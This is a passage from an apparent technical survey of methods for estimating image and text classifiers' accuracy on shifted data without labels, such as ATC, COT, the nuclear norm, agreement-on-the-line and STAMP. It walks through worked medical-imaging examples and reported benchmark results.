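On natural shifts, the plain subtraction has a lower error than mean confidence, but their uncertainty ranges (±1.6 and ±1.9 points) overlap. The regression gives a clearer improvement. Confidence also did better than entropy in a fair comparison, where both measures went through the same procedure. Guillory and colleagues point out that DoC does so using only the largest probability.

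The Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of features, ties with DoC on unseen corruptions but does worse than uncorrected confidence on natural shifts. Two other measures, based on how easily a classifier can tell source features from target features, barely do better than assuming no loss of accuracy. Using artificial corruptions for both fitting and evaluation can therefore make a predictor look much better than it is.

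DoC's regression can also give poor predictions. It helped less, or not at all, for networks trained partly on artificially corrupted images. These networks are unusually accurate on corrupted images, so a line fitted on such images is of little use for predicting their accuracy on sketches. DoC was less accurate than mean confidence on two of eight kinds of corruption, both blurs.

The hardest test was ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs collected to make ImageNet classifiers fail. Mean confidence was off by 47.6 points and DoC by 38.9. Fitting the line on natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced DoC's error to 29.3 points, still far too large to be useful. DoC relies on a drop in confidence, which is small when a network is confident in its mistakes.

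Whether the subtraction helps depends on the task. For a single network, source accuracy and source confidence are fixed, so plain DoC ranks target sets in the same order as mean confidence. The subtraction can change a ranking only when the ranking includes different networks, because each network gets its own correction.

### Counting predictions above a threshold

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces the average with a count:

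1. Measure the network's error on held-out source data.
2. Find a threshold t such that the share of source images with a confidence below t equals that error.
3. Estimate target accuracy as the share of target images with a confidence above t.

The source error in the example is 20%, so two of the ten source images must fall below the threshold. Any t between 0.65 and 0.80 works. With t = 0.7, four of the ten target images fall below it, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Mean confidence gave 77% and DoC 71% for the same images.

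ATC's accuracy estimate is correct when the number of wrong predictions above the threshold t equals the number of right predictions below it. The choice of t makes these numbers equal on the source data, and the method assumes they remain equal after the shift.

The threshold also removes much of the dependence on temperature. Doubling a two-class network's logits raises every confidence but keeps the images in the same order, so the threshold rises too and the count does not change. With more than two classes, changing the temperature can reorder some images, which can change the count.

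Garg and colleagues also use a version that scores each image by its negative entropy, Σ_k p_k log p_k, and otherwise follows the same steps. Its output is a share of images, so unlike entropy itself, it is on the same scale as accuracy. The two versions give identical estimates when there are two classes, because entropy then depends only on confidence, but they can differ when there are more, because images with equal confidence can then have different entropies.

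In Garg and colleagues' experiments, which included corrupted images, re-collected test sets and satellite images, ATC estimated target accuracy two to four times as accurately as earlier methods. ATC did less well when the target data contained new subpopulations of familiar classes, such as dog breeds missing from the source data, because the source data don't show how confidence relates to accuracy on those subpopulations.

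### Why every correction needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues' earlier result, that no method can be right for every classifier and every shift, has a short proof. The proof uses two possible relations between image and label, p and q, that both fit the source data and the unlabelled target images.

1. Let a classifier f choose, for each target image x, the class k with the largest difference p(k|x) − q(k|x).
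2. The probabilities add up to one under both relations, so the differences add up to zero. Wherever p and q disagree, the largest difference must be positive.
3. The accuracy of f is the average of p(f(x)|x) if p is true and the average of q(f(x)|x) if q is true. By step 2, the first average is higher.

If two relations between inputs and labels fit the data but imply different accuracies, any method returns the same estimate for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. If only one relation fits, it determines the accuracy, which is the average of p(f(x)|x).

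The classifier in the earlier X-ray example is of this kind. The chance of pneumonia given a shadow is 50% under covariate shift and 86% under label shift, and the chance without a shadow is zero under both. The relations therefore differ only for images with a shadow, and "pneumonia" is the class for which they differ in the required direction.

Someone who knew the true relation could also build the optimal classifier by always predicting the most probable class. Garg and colleagues therefore say that identifying accuracy is, in general, as hard as identifying the optimal classifier.

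### Detecting collapse

Neither DoC nor ATC takes into account which classes a network predicts. Both would still estimate high accuracy for the Camelyon17 network that classified every patch from hospital 5 as normal after entropy minimisation, if its confidence stayed high. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, argue that a score should be higher when a network is confident on each image and when its predictions cover all the classes. They call the second property dispersity.

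The most direct repair to mean entropy adds a term for the classes. One averages the probability lists of all the target images, computes the entropy of that average list and subtracts the mean entropy:

IM = H(average of p_i) − average of H(p_i)

The information maximisation (IM) score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is highest when the network is certain about each image and predicts all classes equally often. The score is zero for a collapsed network, which confidently assigns every image to the same class, because both entropies are zero. It is also zero for a network that gives every class the same probability on every image, because both entropies are at their maximum and cancel.

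The nuclear norm, which Deng and colleagues first proposed for this purpose in 2023, combines the same two properties in a different way. It arranges the predictions in a matrix P, with one row for each of n images and one column for each of K classes, and adds up the matrix's singular values:

score = (sum of singular values of P) / √(min(n, K) · n)

The singular values measure how far the rows of the matrix extend in independent directions. If a network is certain about every image, they are the square roots of the numbers of images it assigns to each class. For 100 images divided equally between two classes, the sum is √50 + √50 = 14.1, and dividing by √200 gives a score of 1. If all 100 are assigned to one class, the sum is √100 = 10 and the score is 0.71. With ten possible classes instead of two, assigning every image to one class gives a score of 0.32.

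The exponential in the softmax function exaggerates large logits, so MaNo, a score from 2024, sometimes replaces exp(z) with 1 + z + z²/2. It decides whether to do this based on how far the softmax probabilities are from uniform on average. With the replacement, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12. Doubling the logits raises the largest share to 0.68, whereas under softmax it rises from 0.67 to 0.87. The replacement also gives a logit of −4 the same weight as a logit of 2, because the formula equals 5 for both.

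With q_ik as the resulting share of class k for image i, the score is

MaNo = ((1/nK) Σ_i Σ_k q_ik⁴)^(1/4)

The fourth power raises the score when one class dominates a row. The sum treats all entries alike, so it doesn't matter which class dominates. A collapsed network therefore gets the same MaNo score as an equally confident network that uses every class.

### Matching predictions to source labels

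Confidence optimal transport (COT) detects collapse by requiring the target predictions to fit the class proportions of the source data. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, define its error estimate as a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average cost of turning one distribution into another. In practice it works as follows:

1. Prepare one label for each target image, with the classes in the same proportions as in the source data.
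2. Assign the labels to the images at the lowest total cost. Giving class k to an image costs 1 − p_k, where p_k is the probability that the network gave to that class.
3. Use the average cost as the estimated error.

Suppose a network gives four tissue patches probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being normal, and half the source patches are normal. Mean confidence is 0.75. COT has to label two patches as tumours, and it picks the last two because they have the lowest probabilities of being normal. One minus the probability of the assigned label is then 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 for the four patches. The average is 0.4, so the estimated accuracy is 60%.

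COT's accuracy estimate is never higher than mean confidence, because no class has a higher probability than the predicted one. Lu and colleagues consider this an advantage, since they find that estimates of error are far more often too low than too high.

They also prove that the estimated error has a lower limit that does not depend on calibration. For example, before entropy minimisation, the Camelyon17 network classified 85% of the patches from hospital 5 as normal. If half the source patches were normal, COT must give at least 35% of the target patches a label other than the predicted one. The probability of a class the network did not choose can't exceed one half, so COT's estimated error is at least 17.5% however confident the network is. If the network is certain about those patches, the estimate rises to 35%.

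A variant, COTT, applies a threshold to the individual costs instead of averaging them, much as ATC does with confidences.

An earlier paper, *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (COT, 2023), reports that the method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of images, but batches of 2,000 are large enough for good estimates. Splitting 20,000 images into ten batches would cut the time by a factor of about 100. The paper says the case for COT rested mostly on heuristics and observed results.

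### When class proportions change

Penalising predictions for being spread unevenly across classes makes sense only if the true classes are more balanced than the predictions. The table compares the scores in five simple cases with two classes, healthy and pneumonia. The source data have equal numbers of each, and MaNo's shares are assumed to equal the network's probabilities.

| Target patients with pneumonia | Predictions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | IM | Nuclear norm | MaNo | Accuracy according to COT |
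| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | certain and all right | 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 100% |
| 50% | certain, all "healthy" | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.5 for each class | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 20% | certain and all right | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 70% |
| 20% | certain, half "pneumonia" | at most 70% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 100% |

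While the classes stay balanced, IM, the nuclear norm and COT detect the collapsed network, but mean confidence and MaNo do not. When pneumonia becomes rarer, the first three scores, which measure spread, rank the network that predicts it too often above the other. COT has the largest absolute error because it is still calculated as if half the patients were ill. The change doesn't affect mean confidence or MaNo, but they still don't distinguish between the two networks.

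A hospital that knows roughly how common pneumonia is among its patients could give COT those proportions instead of the source proportions. The estimates in the last two rows would then be 100% and 70%. COT would still miss fully confident mistakes that cancel out, such as ten sick patients classified as healthy and ten healthy ones as sick.

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance by removing images from corrupted versions of ImageNet, so that the rarest class had between 10% and 80% as many images as the most common. They used one Vision Transformer and compared its accuracy with lines fitted on balanced sets. Mean confidence and DoC stayed close to accuracy at every level of imbalance. The nuclear norm, IM and COT were reliable when the rarest class had at least 40% as many images as the most common, but deteriorated below that. Scores that ignored confidence and used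 only the spread of predictions did badly at every level.

Naturally unbalanced data affects some of the three combined scores more than others. On iWildCam, where some animals are far more common than others, IM tended slightly to rank less accurate networks higher (ρ = −0.19), while the nuclear norm and COT reached 0.88 and 0.86. Mean confidence did better than all three, with 0.91.

### One network on many sets, many networks on one

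Deng and colleagues compared twelve scores on both ranking tasks. For the first, they kept each network fixed and measured how closely its score followed its accuracy across many target sets, most of them artificially corrupted. The table shows the average R² for several networks in each group. CUB-200 contains 200 bird species, and ImageNet-3D uses scene depth to simulate effects such as fog and camera movement.

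| Score | CIFAR-10 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean confidence | 0.891 | 0.772 | 0.876 | 0.956 |
| Mean entropy | 0.888 | 0.769 | 0.831 | 0.916 |
| DoC | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.874 | 0.953 |
| ATC | 0.902 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.985 |
| MaNo | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.814 | 0.934 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.975 |
| COT | 0.986 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.964 |

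DoC performs almost the same as mean confidence here, as expected when the network is fixed. The small differences probably come from Deng and colleagues fitting their lines on a probit scale. ATC brings no consistent gain either. The nuclear norm and COT improve on mean entropy in every column, and their advantage is largest where entropy does worst. For ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C, mean entropy has an R² of 0.355, compared with 0.967 for the nuclear norm.

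For the second task, Deng and colleagues ranked many networks on one target set at a time. They used 180 public ImageNet classifiers and 90 vision-language models, which can classify images from written class names. They also used 65 CIFAR-10 networks and others for Camelyon17, DomainNet and iWildCam, the three sets in the "Other" column. The figures are averages of Spearman's ρ.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Other | Average |
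| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean confidence | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.567 | 0.656 |
| Mean entropy | 0.665 | 0.553 | 0.523 | 0.580 |
| DoC | 0.935 | 0.753 | 0.547 | 0.746 |
| ATC | 0.942 | 0.788 | 0.551 | 0.760 |
| MaNo | 0.801 | 0.623 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
| COT | 0.879 | 0.850 | 0.814 | 0.848 |

Mean entropy is the weakest of these seven scores at choosing between networks, and its ρ drops to 0.400 on ImageNet-V2. This fits the concern that entropy reflects differences in networks' design and training as well as their accuracy. The correction in DoC matters here because it differs between networks. It raises the ρ of mean confidence from 0.809 to 0.935 on the ImageNet sets.

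Part of this gain may come from source accuracy, which DoC and ATC both use, rather than from the target images. Miller and colleagues found that source accuracy by itself predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, and both methods reach 0.99 on that set. On Camelyon17, where source accuracy is a poor predictor, DoC falls to 0.05 and ATC to 0.11. Deng and colleagues did not include source accuracy among their twelve scores, so their study does not show how much the two methods improve on it.

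The nuclear norm reaches a ρ of 0.77 on Camelyon17, and COT reaches 0.68. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, the nuclear norm reaches 0.94 and COT 0.96, while mean confidence reaches only 0.05. A score that ignores confidence and measures only how far the counts of predicted classes are from equal also reaches 0.96 on the noisy images. The networks that fail on these images evidently do so by predicting a few classes too often.

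These results depend on the test sets having balanced classes. The corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet keep the equal class sizes of the originals, so an uneven spread of predictions on them always means that some are wrong. Converting the nuclear norm to a percentage accuracy also requires a fitted line. Deng and colleagues fit that line on labelled corrupted images, and the natural test sets mostly fall close to it.

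### Learning where a network is right

ATC applies the same threshold to every class, but a network may be reliable at a confidence of 0.8 for one class and unreliable at 0.95 for another. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) shows such a difference on Waterbirds, where mistakes persist at higher confidence for one class than for the other. Its method learns from held-out source data which combinations of logits go with correct predictions.

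ALSA places a number of reference points, called anchors, among the logits. Each anchor j has a position a_j, a strength s_j and a setting v_j that controls how quickly its influence fades with distance. A positive strength marks a region where the network tends to be right, and a negative one a region where it tends to be wrong. For an image with logits z,

P(correct) = sigmoid( Σ_j s_j exp(−v_j² d(z, a_j)²) )

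where d is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of logits, and the sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability. Liu and colleagues adjust the anchors until the probabilities fit the known right and wrong predictions on source data, and stop when their average equals source accuracy. The estimate for the target data is the average probability there. Images far from every anchor would get a probability of about one half, so ALSA gives them the chance level, 1/K, instead.

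Liu and colleagues motivate ALSA by noting that softmax discards information about the size of the logits. But ALSA compares lists of logits by the angle between them, which does not depend on their size. It therefore treats logits of (2, 0) and (4, 0) alike, although softmax gives confidences of 0.88 and 0.98. As a result, the estimate is unaffected by changes of temperature, but it ignores a difference that often indicates how reliable a prediction is.

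The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points from Liu and colleagues' experiments, using the version of ALSA defined above.

| Target data | Mean confidence | DoC | ATC | COT | ALSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.82 | 4.69 | 1.27 | 3.02 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 7.97 | 7.84 | 4.59 | 6.20 | 4.19 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 6.57 | 6.44 | 2.28 | 3.18 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 9.46 | 7.80 | 3.85 | 2.41 | 6.56 |
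| ImageNet-V2 | 3.63 | 2.68 | 0.75 | 9.57 | 3.22 |
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.55 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Amazon reviews, set 1 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 5.90 | 3.39 | 0.97 |
| Amazon reviews, set 2 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 5.82 | 4.18 | 1.17 |
| MNIST-M (altered digits) | 13.27 | 13.44 | 13.63 | 4.96 | 3.09 |
| Office-31 (objects in other image styles) | 38.67 | 34.47 | 41.55 | 11.40 | 7.77 |
| Scientific papers from later years | 9.06 | 3.67 | 25.31 | 12.09 | 1.30 |

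ALSA beats mean confidence on all eleven sets, DoC on ten, COT on nine and ATC on eight. ATC does well on re-collected and corrupted photographs, which researchers use most often to test such methods. It does worse than mean confidence on the reviews and much worse on the scientific papers, which networks classify using the citations between them. ALSA loses to both ATC and COT on the corrupted photographs, and to ATC on ImageNet-V2. ALSA's developers made this comparison, and they had more reason to tune their own method than the others.

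An estimate can be close to the true accuracy without following its changes. With one of the four network designs for the scientific papers, mean confidence was off by 30.1 points and ALSA by only 2.1. But the correlation between estimated and true accuracy over the years was 0.85 for mean confidence and 0.46 for ALSA. Mean confidence would have been better for finding the years in which the network did worst, and ALSA for judging whether the network was good enough to use.

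### Learning from many networks

Each method so far starts afresh with every network. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, instead train a single estimator on many networks, on the theory that accuracy falls in similar ways in all of them. Their system, MetaEvaluator, works in three stages:

1. For each network in a reference pool, it measures how far the network's internal features move between its training data and many labelled target sets, and records the true accuracy on each set.
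2. It trains a small neural network to predict accuracy from these distances. The predictor also receives a short list of numbers, the context vector, which describes the network under evaluation.
3. For a new network, it leaves the predictor unchanged and adjusts only the context vector, using labelled shifted sets. It can then estimate accuracy on unlabelled data.

To get enough shifted sets, Pham and colleagues used image generators to change the lighting, materials, camera angle or background of existing pictures, and kept about 2.5 million of the resulting images. They tested MetaEvaluator on five image networks outside the reference pool. MetaEvaluator's mean absolute error was 3.8 percentage points, compared with 11.8 for Deng and Zheng's regression on artificial test sets, 16.6 for DoC and 17.5 for ATC.

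DoC and ATC are at a disadvantage in this comparison because their basic forms use labels only from the source data, while MetaEvaluator also uses the new network's accuracy on labelled shifted sets. A better comparison is with a simpler method that uses the same sets. Pham and colleagues averaged the new network's accuracy on the labelled sets most similar to the target data, which gave errors of about 10 points. The extra labels therefore explain only part of MetaEvaluator's advantage.

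The small context vector also appears to reduce error. In a separate test, a standard method that adjusts all the predictor's weights for each new network had an error of 11.6 points, against 3.3 for MetaEvaluator. Pham and colleagues do not report results for mean confidence or mean entropy, so the gain over those averages is unknown.

Preparing the data and training the predictor took about three hours, and each new network then took one or two minutes. Methods that retrain each time needed about three hours per network, so a group that receives new models every week would save a lot of time with the predictor. The developers of a single X-ray model would first have to assemble a pool of comparable networks and a varied collection of labelled, shifted X-rays. With such a collection, they could already fit the simpler regressions.

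## Agreement between networks and stability under changes to the input

Confidence comes from running one network once on one image. Researchers can also test predictions by training a second network and counting how often its predicted class differs from the first's, or by altering the images and counting how often the first network's predicted class changes. Both counts depend only on the predicted classes, so doubling the logits changes mean entropy but not the counts.

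### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Suppose two networks choose between two classes, each has an error of ε, and both are wrong on a share s of the images. Each is then wrong by itself on a share ε − s, and these are exactly the images on which they disagree:

disagreement = 2(ε − s)

If two networks each have error ε on a two-class task, their disagreement is 2ε when they have no mistakes in common and zero when they make all the same mistakes. It equals ε only if they share exactly half of their mistakes (s = ε/2, where s is the fraction of inputs both get wrong), and there is no obvious reason why they should. With more classes, two networks can also give different wrong answers to the same input, but disagreement still ranges from 0 to 2ε.

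In practice, the rate at which networks disagree is often close to their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained networks with the same design and settings and compared them on held-out CIFAR-10 images. The table gives averages over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 images.

| What differs between the two networks | Error | Disagreement |
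| --- | --- | --- |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The last two rows are the most useful in practice, because a developer can train both networks on all the labelled images. The disagreement between such networks is only about three points below the error, even though one would expect them to share most of their mistakes. When Jiang and colleagues varied settings such as width, depth and batch size, the R² between disagreement and error was generally above 0.85, but it was only around 0.7 among networks that were all trained with data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images) or all without it.

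Jiang and colleagues explain the match by the calibration of the ensemble of all networks that the same training procedure could produce with different random seeds. The ensemble's confidence in a class is the share of its networks that vote for that class. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all X-rays for which a share q of the networks vote "pneumonia", a share q show pneumonia.

1. Two randomly chosen networks disagree if one votes "pneumonia" and the other does not, which has probability 2q(1 − q).
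2. If the vote shares are calibrated, a share q of these patients have pneumonia. A randomly chosen network misses a share 1 − q of them and wrongly diagnoses a share q of the healthy ones. Its error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

For q = 0.8, disagreement and error are both 32%. Since they match at every q, they match over the whole data set, but they need not match on a single image. If every network makes the same mistake on an image, disagreement is zero and error is one. Under calibration, other images must make up the difference.

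The vote shares have to be calibrated on the target data, much the same condition that mean confidence needs. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular because checking this condition takes target labels, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration was worse on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10. On both sets, it also got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. The error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the relation can hold when calibration is poor, but then the theorem does not explain it.

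Kirsch and Gal also show that expected disagreement is the average of 1 − Σ_k p_k², where p_k is the share of votes for class k. This is similar to mean entropy, with vote shares in place of softmax probabilities and −log p replaced by its linear approximation, 1 − p.

The evidence on shifted data is mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of pretrained networks on each of the four PACS styles and tested them on the others. Disagreement was close to the error for nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

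The main risk in using disagreement to predict error is that the networks may make the same mistakes. Suppose two networks that judge hair colour each have an error of 10% on the source photographs and share half of their mistakes, so they disagree on 10%. On photographs of blond men, each network's error rises to 40%, but because both rely on sex as a clue, they are wrong together on 36%. Their disagreement therefore falls slightly, to 2 × (40% − 36%) = 8%, even though their error has quadrupled.

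### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that agreement can be useful even when disagreement does not equal the error. For each pair of networks, they plotted agreement on target data against agreement on source data, after applying the probit function to both. When the networks' accuracies, plotted the same way, lie on a line, the agreement rates do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and offset. The agreement line can be fitted without target labels, so its slope and offset can be used to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

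Suppose a hospital in Guangzhou is considering three X-ray models, A, B and C, with in-distribution accuracies of 94%, 92% and 88%. It measures how often each pair gives the same diagnosis.

| Pair | Agreement on source data | Probit | Agreement on target data | Probit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 95% | 1.645 | 87% | 1.126 |
| A and C | 90% | 1.282 | 80% | 0.842 |
| B and C | 85% | 1.036 | 74% | 0.643 |

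The best line through the three points is

probit of target agreement = 0.793 × probit of source agreement − 0.177

The hospital applies the same line to accuracy. The probit of A's in-distribution accuracy, 94%, is 1.555, and 0.793 × 1.555 − 0.177 = 1.056, which corresponds to an estimated out-of-distribution accuracy of 85%. The estimates for B and C are 83% and 77%.

This is the simple version, ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how much each network agrees with the others on the target data. For networks h and h′ with slope a, it sets

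average target probit accuracy = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × (average source probit accuracy − Φ⁻¹(source agreement))

This gives one equation per pair of networks. Solving the equations together gives an estimate for each network, but requires at least three networks. In the example, no estimate changes by more than 0.2 points, because the pairs already lie close to the line.

Baek and colleagues tested both versions on hundreds of networks of many designs. The last four columns give the mean absolute error in percentage points. "Disagreement" means using the disagreement rate itself as the predicted error.

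| Target data | R² of accuracy line | R² of agreement line | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 2.57 |
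| FMoW | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 6.01 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 8.31 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |

The linear fit for agreement is weak on iWildCam and Camelyon17, where the linear fit for accuracy is weak too. A developer can therefore check the agreement fit, which needs no labels, before relying on the estimate or choosing a network by in-distribution accuracy. ATC and mean confidence have no such check. ALine-D still had a lower error than ATC on both datasets, but mean confidence had the lowest error of the three on iWildCam, at 4.46 points.

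The accuracy and agreement lines can differ even when both fit well. On CIFAR-10.2, both have an R² above 0.99, but the slope is 0.768 for accuracy and 0.839 for agreement. For a network with 95% in-distribution accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line predicts 83.6%.

The match also seems to be limited to neural networks. Random forests and nearest neighbours share the networks' accuracy line, but on foggy CIFAR-10 images their agreement lines had a different slope or offset. The set of networks can, however, consist of versions of one network saved at different stages of training. When Baek and colleagues used such a set, the mean absolute error in predicted accuracy was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2, so a developer with a single model can avoid training others.

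Shared mistakes can make this method overestimate accuracy without weakening the linear fit. Suppose 10% of the Guangzhou images now come from a new scanner, and all three models give each of these images the same wrong label. Agreement on those images is 100%, so the three target agreement rates rise to 88.3%, 82% and 76.6%, which still lie almost exactly on a line. If the original estimate of 85% for model A was right, its true accuracy falls to 77% while the estimate rises to 87%.

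### Comparing a network with a foundation model

Networks trained on the same source data probably learn many of the same misleading clues. A model with different training is less likely to share them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, therefore compare the specialised network with a foundation model, a general model trained on large and varied data. They use two vision-language models, CLIP and SigLIP. Their method, FRAP, has four steps:

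1. Choose a temperature for the foundation model that brings its probabilities on the target images as close as possible to those of the specialised network. Without this step, CLIP's probabilities are nearly equal for all classes.
2. For each image, average the two lists of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Score the image by Σ_k p_k r_k, where p is the specialised network's list and r is the average from step 2. The score is high when both put most of their probability on the same class.
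4. Convert the scores into an estimated error with a threshold set on source data, as in ATC.

Li and colleagues compared methods on 18 groups of target sets, including digits, everyday objects and satellite images. The table gives the average of the mean absolute errors, in percentage points.

| Method | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Disagreement between two seeds | 14.87 |
| Mean confidence | 12.30 |
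| CLIP's predicted classes used as the true labels | 10.32 |
| ATC | 8.45 |
| FRAP with random probabilities instead of a foundation model | 8.10 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.32 |
| COTT | 6.72 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |
| FRAP with SigLIP and a fixed temperature | 5.65 |

FRAP with CLIP is only 0.19 points ahead of COTT (optimal transport with a threshold), and each has the lowest error on six of the 18 groups. The gain from CLIP depends heavily on the images. FRAP was off by 2.1 points on natural variants of CIFAR-10, where COTT was off by 12.0, but by 12.4 points on handwritten digits, where mean confidence was off by 2.0.

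Random probabilities give surprisingly good results. The average in step 2 includes the specialised network's own prediction, so the score still reflects that network's confidence when the other model contributes no information. Replacing the random probabilities with those of a real foundation model, CLIP, reduces the error by another 1.6 points. With SigLIP, learning the temperature, as Li and colleagues recommend, gave worse estimates than using a fixed value. None of the tests used medical images, and a general model may have learned too little about X-rays to correct a specialised one.

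### Stability when the input changes

A developer with one network can alter the images instead. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, make ten altered copies of each target input and classify them all. The score for an input x is the share of copies in the most common class:

invariance(x) = max_k (share of altered copies of x classified as k)

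If a network classifies eight altered copies of an X-ray as healthy and two as pneumonia, the score for that X-ray is 0.8. The predictor, now known as neighbourhood invariance, is the average score over the target set. For images, Ng and colleagues apply random combinations of standard alterations or erase random patches. For text, they replace or rearrange words, or translate a passage into another language and back.

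Neighbourhood invariance was tested on 3,222 models and more than 100 combinations of training and target data. The 268 image models classified small photographs or digits. Of the 2,954 text models, one group predicted the star rating of Amazon reviews from other product categories, and another judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another. Neighbourhood invariance beat the competing measures in every combination of experimental setting and evaluation metric except one, but the evidence is much broader for text than for images.

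Some of the correlation may come from how Ng and colleagues created the models. For most experiments, they had to train some models on deliberately wrong labels to get a wide enough range of accuracies. Wrong labels could make a model both less accurate and less stable, and the models a hospital compares rarely differ in this way. Ng and colleagues also needed target labels to estimate accuracy, because they fitted the line from invariance to accuracy using other models' accuracies on the same target set.

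Neighbourhood invariance has the same weakness as mean entropy when a network collapses. A network that classifies every image as healthy never changes its answer, so it scores a perfect 1. A network can also score well by relying on a misleading clue that survives the alterations. Changing the brightness of a photograph does not hide that it shows a man, so a network that predicts hair colour from sex will repeat its mistakes on the altered copies. The choice of alterations also matters, because turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and the network should then change its answer.

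### Using only pairs of source images

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, a preprint from September 2026, measure stability without any target data. They compare a network's output on pairs of source images. Related pairs are X-rays of the same patient at different visits or, for ImageNet, different photographs of the same class. Random pairs show different patients or classes. With p(x) as the list of output probabilities for image x,

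SV = average of ‖p(a) − p(b)‖² over related pairs

AV = average of ‖p(a) − p(b)‖² over random pairs

STAMP = 1 − SV / (AV + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The STAMP score is high when outputs vary little between related images but a lot between unrelated ones. One of the X-ray networks has an SV of 0.00500 and an AV of 0.02238, so its score is about 0.78.

When related images are independent draws from one class, the ratio SV/AV estimates the share of the output variance that lies within classes, and STAMP estimates the share between classes. This is because the expected squared distance between two independent draws is twice their variance. The argument does not strictly cover repeated X-rays of one patient, which are not independent.

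Dividing by AV also stops a network from scoring well just because all its outputs are similar. But if the output never changes, SV and AV are both zero and the formula gives a perfect score of 1, so users have to remove such networks first.

Mahbub and Biswas tested 44 networks that detect up to 14 conditions in chest X-rays. The source data came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUROC, averaged over conditions. For each condition, AUROC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it. The table shows how well STAMP and AUROC on the source data each predict AUROC on four target sets, as measured by Spearman's ρ.

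| Target data | STAMP | Source AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.844 | 0.887 |
| RSNA (pneumonia only) | 0.311 | 0.291 |

Source AUROC did slightly better than STAMP on each of the first three sets, and both did poorly on RSNA. A version of STAMP that used only the pneumonia output reached 0.663 on RSNA, but a fair comparison would need source AUROC for pneumonia alone. Source entropy was almost useless on all four sets, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.03. ATC and agreement on the line averaged only 0.38 and 0.32, but both were designed to estimate accuracy, which can rank networks differently from AUROC.

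STAMP could still be useful if it adds information to source performance. Partial correlation measures this. With x as STAMP, y as target performance and z as source performance, it is

ρ_xy·z = (ρ_xy − ρ_xz ρ_yz) / √((1 − ρ_xz²)(1 − ρ_yz²))

For VinDr-CXR, the partial correlation for STAMP, controlling for source AUROC, is 0.545. This implies a correlation of about 0.80 between STAMP and source AUROC. Reversing their roles in the formula gives a partial correlation of about 0.57 for source AUROC, controlling for STAMP, so each measure adds about as much to a prediction based on the other.

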